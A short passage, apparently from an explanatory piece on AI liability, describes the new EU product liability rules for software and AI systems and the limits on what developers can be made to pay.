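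European law is moving the other way. New product liability rules, which explicitly cover software and AI systems, apply to products that companies put on the EU market after 9 December 2026. People who are injured or whose personal property is damaged by a defective product can claim compensation without proving negligence. If technical complexity makes a defect too hard to prove, a court can presume it. The new rules also end the right of EU countries to cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from the same defect. The old rules allowed caps as low as €70 million.

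These changes will make it harder for a developer to avoid paying compensation it can afford. They neither require the developer to hold insurance nor give victims a claim on anyone else's money, so the most it can lose stays the same. They also exclude businesses' own losses, which would make up much of the damage from an attack on a payments system.
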